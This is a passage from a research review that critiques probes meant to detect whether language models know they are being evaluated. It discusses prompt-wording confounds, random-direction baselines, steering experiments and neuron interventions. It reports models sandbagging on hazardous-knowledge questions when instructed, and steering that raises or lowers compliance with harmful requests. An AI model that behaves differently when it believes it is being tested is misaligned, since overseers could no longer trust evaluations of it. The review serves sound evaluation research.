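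The directions depended on wording too. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Noël concludes that a direction is mainly a property of the prompt that produced it. But the wordings also describe different situations. An agent in the middle of a job and a person in a private chat have little in common apart from not being in a test, so a model that represents its situation in detail should produce different directions for them. The result shows that these probes don't measure a single quantity, but not that models fail to represent the situation, and Noël limits the claim to the method.

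Noël proposes that researchers report the score for every wording, instead of a single score or an average, and combine several descriptions of testing with several of real use. Comparing models reliably would require about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Researchers should also report processing choices, such as which layers and tokens they include, because these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance when Noël varied them as well.

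Another control measures how well a meaningless direction would score. It keeps the whole procedure but randomly reverses some of the pairs:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1.

For four Qwen2.5 models with published scores, such directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published value on average. The result also depended on whether the prompt was in the system or user role. Only one model's published score was at least two standard deviations above this baseline with the system role, and two other models met that threshold with the user role. By contrast, turning the template's reasoning mode on or off in Qwen3 barely changed the range of correlations with size.

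Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held after the only correction Noël could apply. Subtracting the score that comes from choosing the best of many layers lowered the correlation with model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't repeat their experiment with other wordings.

### Evidence that probes detect more than layout

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) offer a more favourable view of the probes. They built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, matched for style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair indicated a real user and the other an evaluator, with lines such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probes separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real conversations in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions did not explain the separation.

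Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and the conversations differ in topic, style and length, but argue that matched pairs make these features unlikely to dominate the probe. Matching does prevent them from defining the direction, but they can still affect the score, as writing style did with the role probes. At several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the direction tended to rank prompts the wrong way round.

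Nayan and colleagues found that probes could be more robust to rewording than the models' own answers. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on reworded versions of other prompts from the dataset. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though rewording reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe therefore did not depend on exact phrasing. However, ordinary words almost completely separate the two classes in this dataset, and paraphrasing may preserve many of these differences in vocabulary.

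### Steering and its side effects

When Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to produce a marker when it detected an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than steering with vectors.

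Other experiments found larger effects from steering. Heidari and colleagues rated how clearly a model's output showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The direction came from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so steering may simply have made words about evaluation more likely.

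Nayan and colleagues also measured compliance with harmful requests. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation" at three layers raised the attack success rate on HarmBench by 7.5 points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by the same amount. Random directions did not reproduce these effects. But across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response reduced compliance by 4.8 points on average. If both interventions changed the same representation, they should have moved behaviour in the same direction. Llama 3.1 8B may differ from the average model, so the mismatch casts doubt on a shared representation but does not rule it out.

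Steering can also change behaviour directly, rather than by changing the model's view of the situation. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tested this in the reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They found neurons whose activity changed when the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, then held those neurons at their usual values for other text. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused harmful requests less often as more neurons were fixed.

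Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' contribution to the refusal direction. By comparing the results, they attributed 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals to that contribution and 4% to 10% to the missing remarks about tests. A change in unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%, because that share also includes the effects of other internal changes. Someone who saw only the drop in refusals might have attributed all of it to evaluation awareness.

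*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. Different interventions can therefore make a model appear more aware of tests.

### What a probe would have to survive

A better crossed experiment would vary the evidence about why the question is being asked, as well as the layout. The question about the playing card could appear with and without its four options. In each layout, one version could give a believable reason for asking, and another could state that a grader will score the answer. If the probe detects only layout, its output should change with the options but not with these added sentences. If it detects the model's representation of the situation, a believable reason for asking should partly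 offset the effect of the options.

The probe should also work under several templates that the model can follow, including some not used to build it. Its score can vary between templates, because a template can be real evidence about the situation, but the score should still differ between tests and real use under each one. Similarly, a direction built from one set of descriptions should work on differently worded descriptions left out of that set, and beat the randomly reversed pairs each time.

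Finally, the probe should pass a mediation test. With the prompt fixed, setting the activations it reads to "real use" should affect behaviour in the same way as a convincing reason for asking, including behaviours unrelated to refusal. The contribution to the refusal direction should stay constant, and random changes of equal size should have little effect. None of these studies combines all four tests. If a probe passed them all, there would be good evidence that it reads a representation of the situation, although the criteria for belief are stricter.
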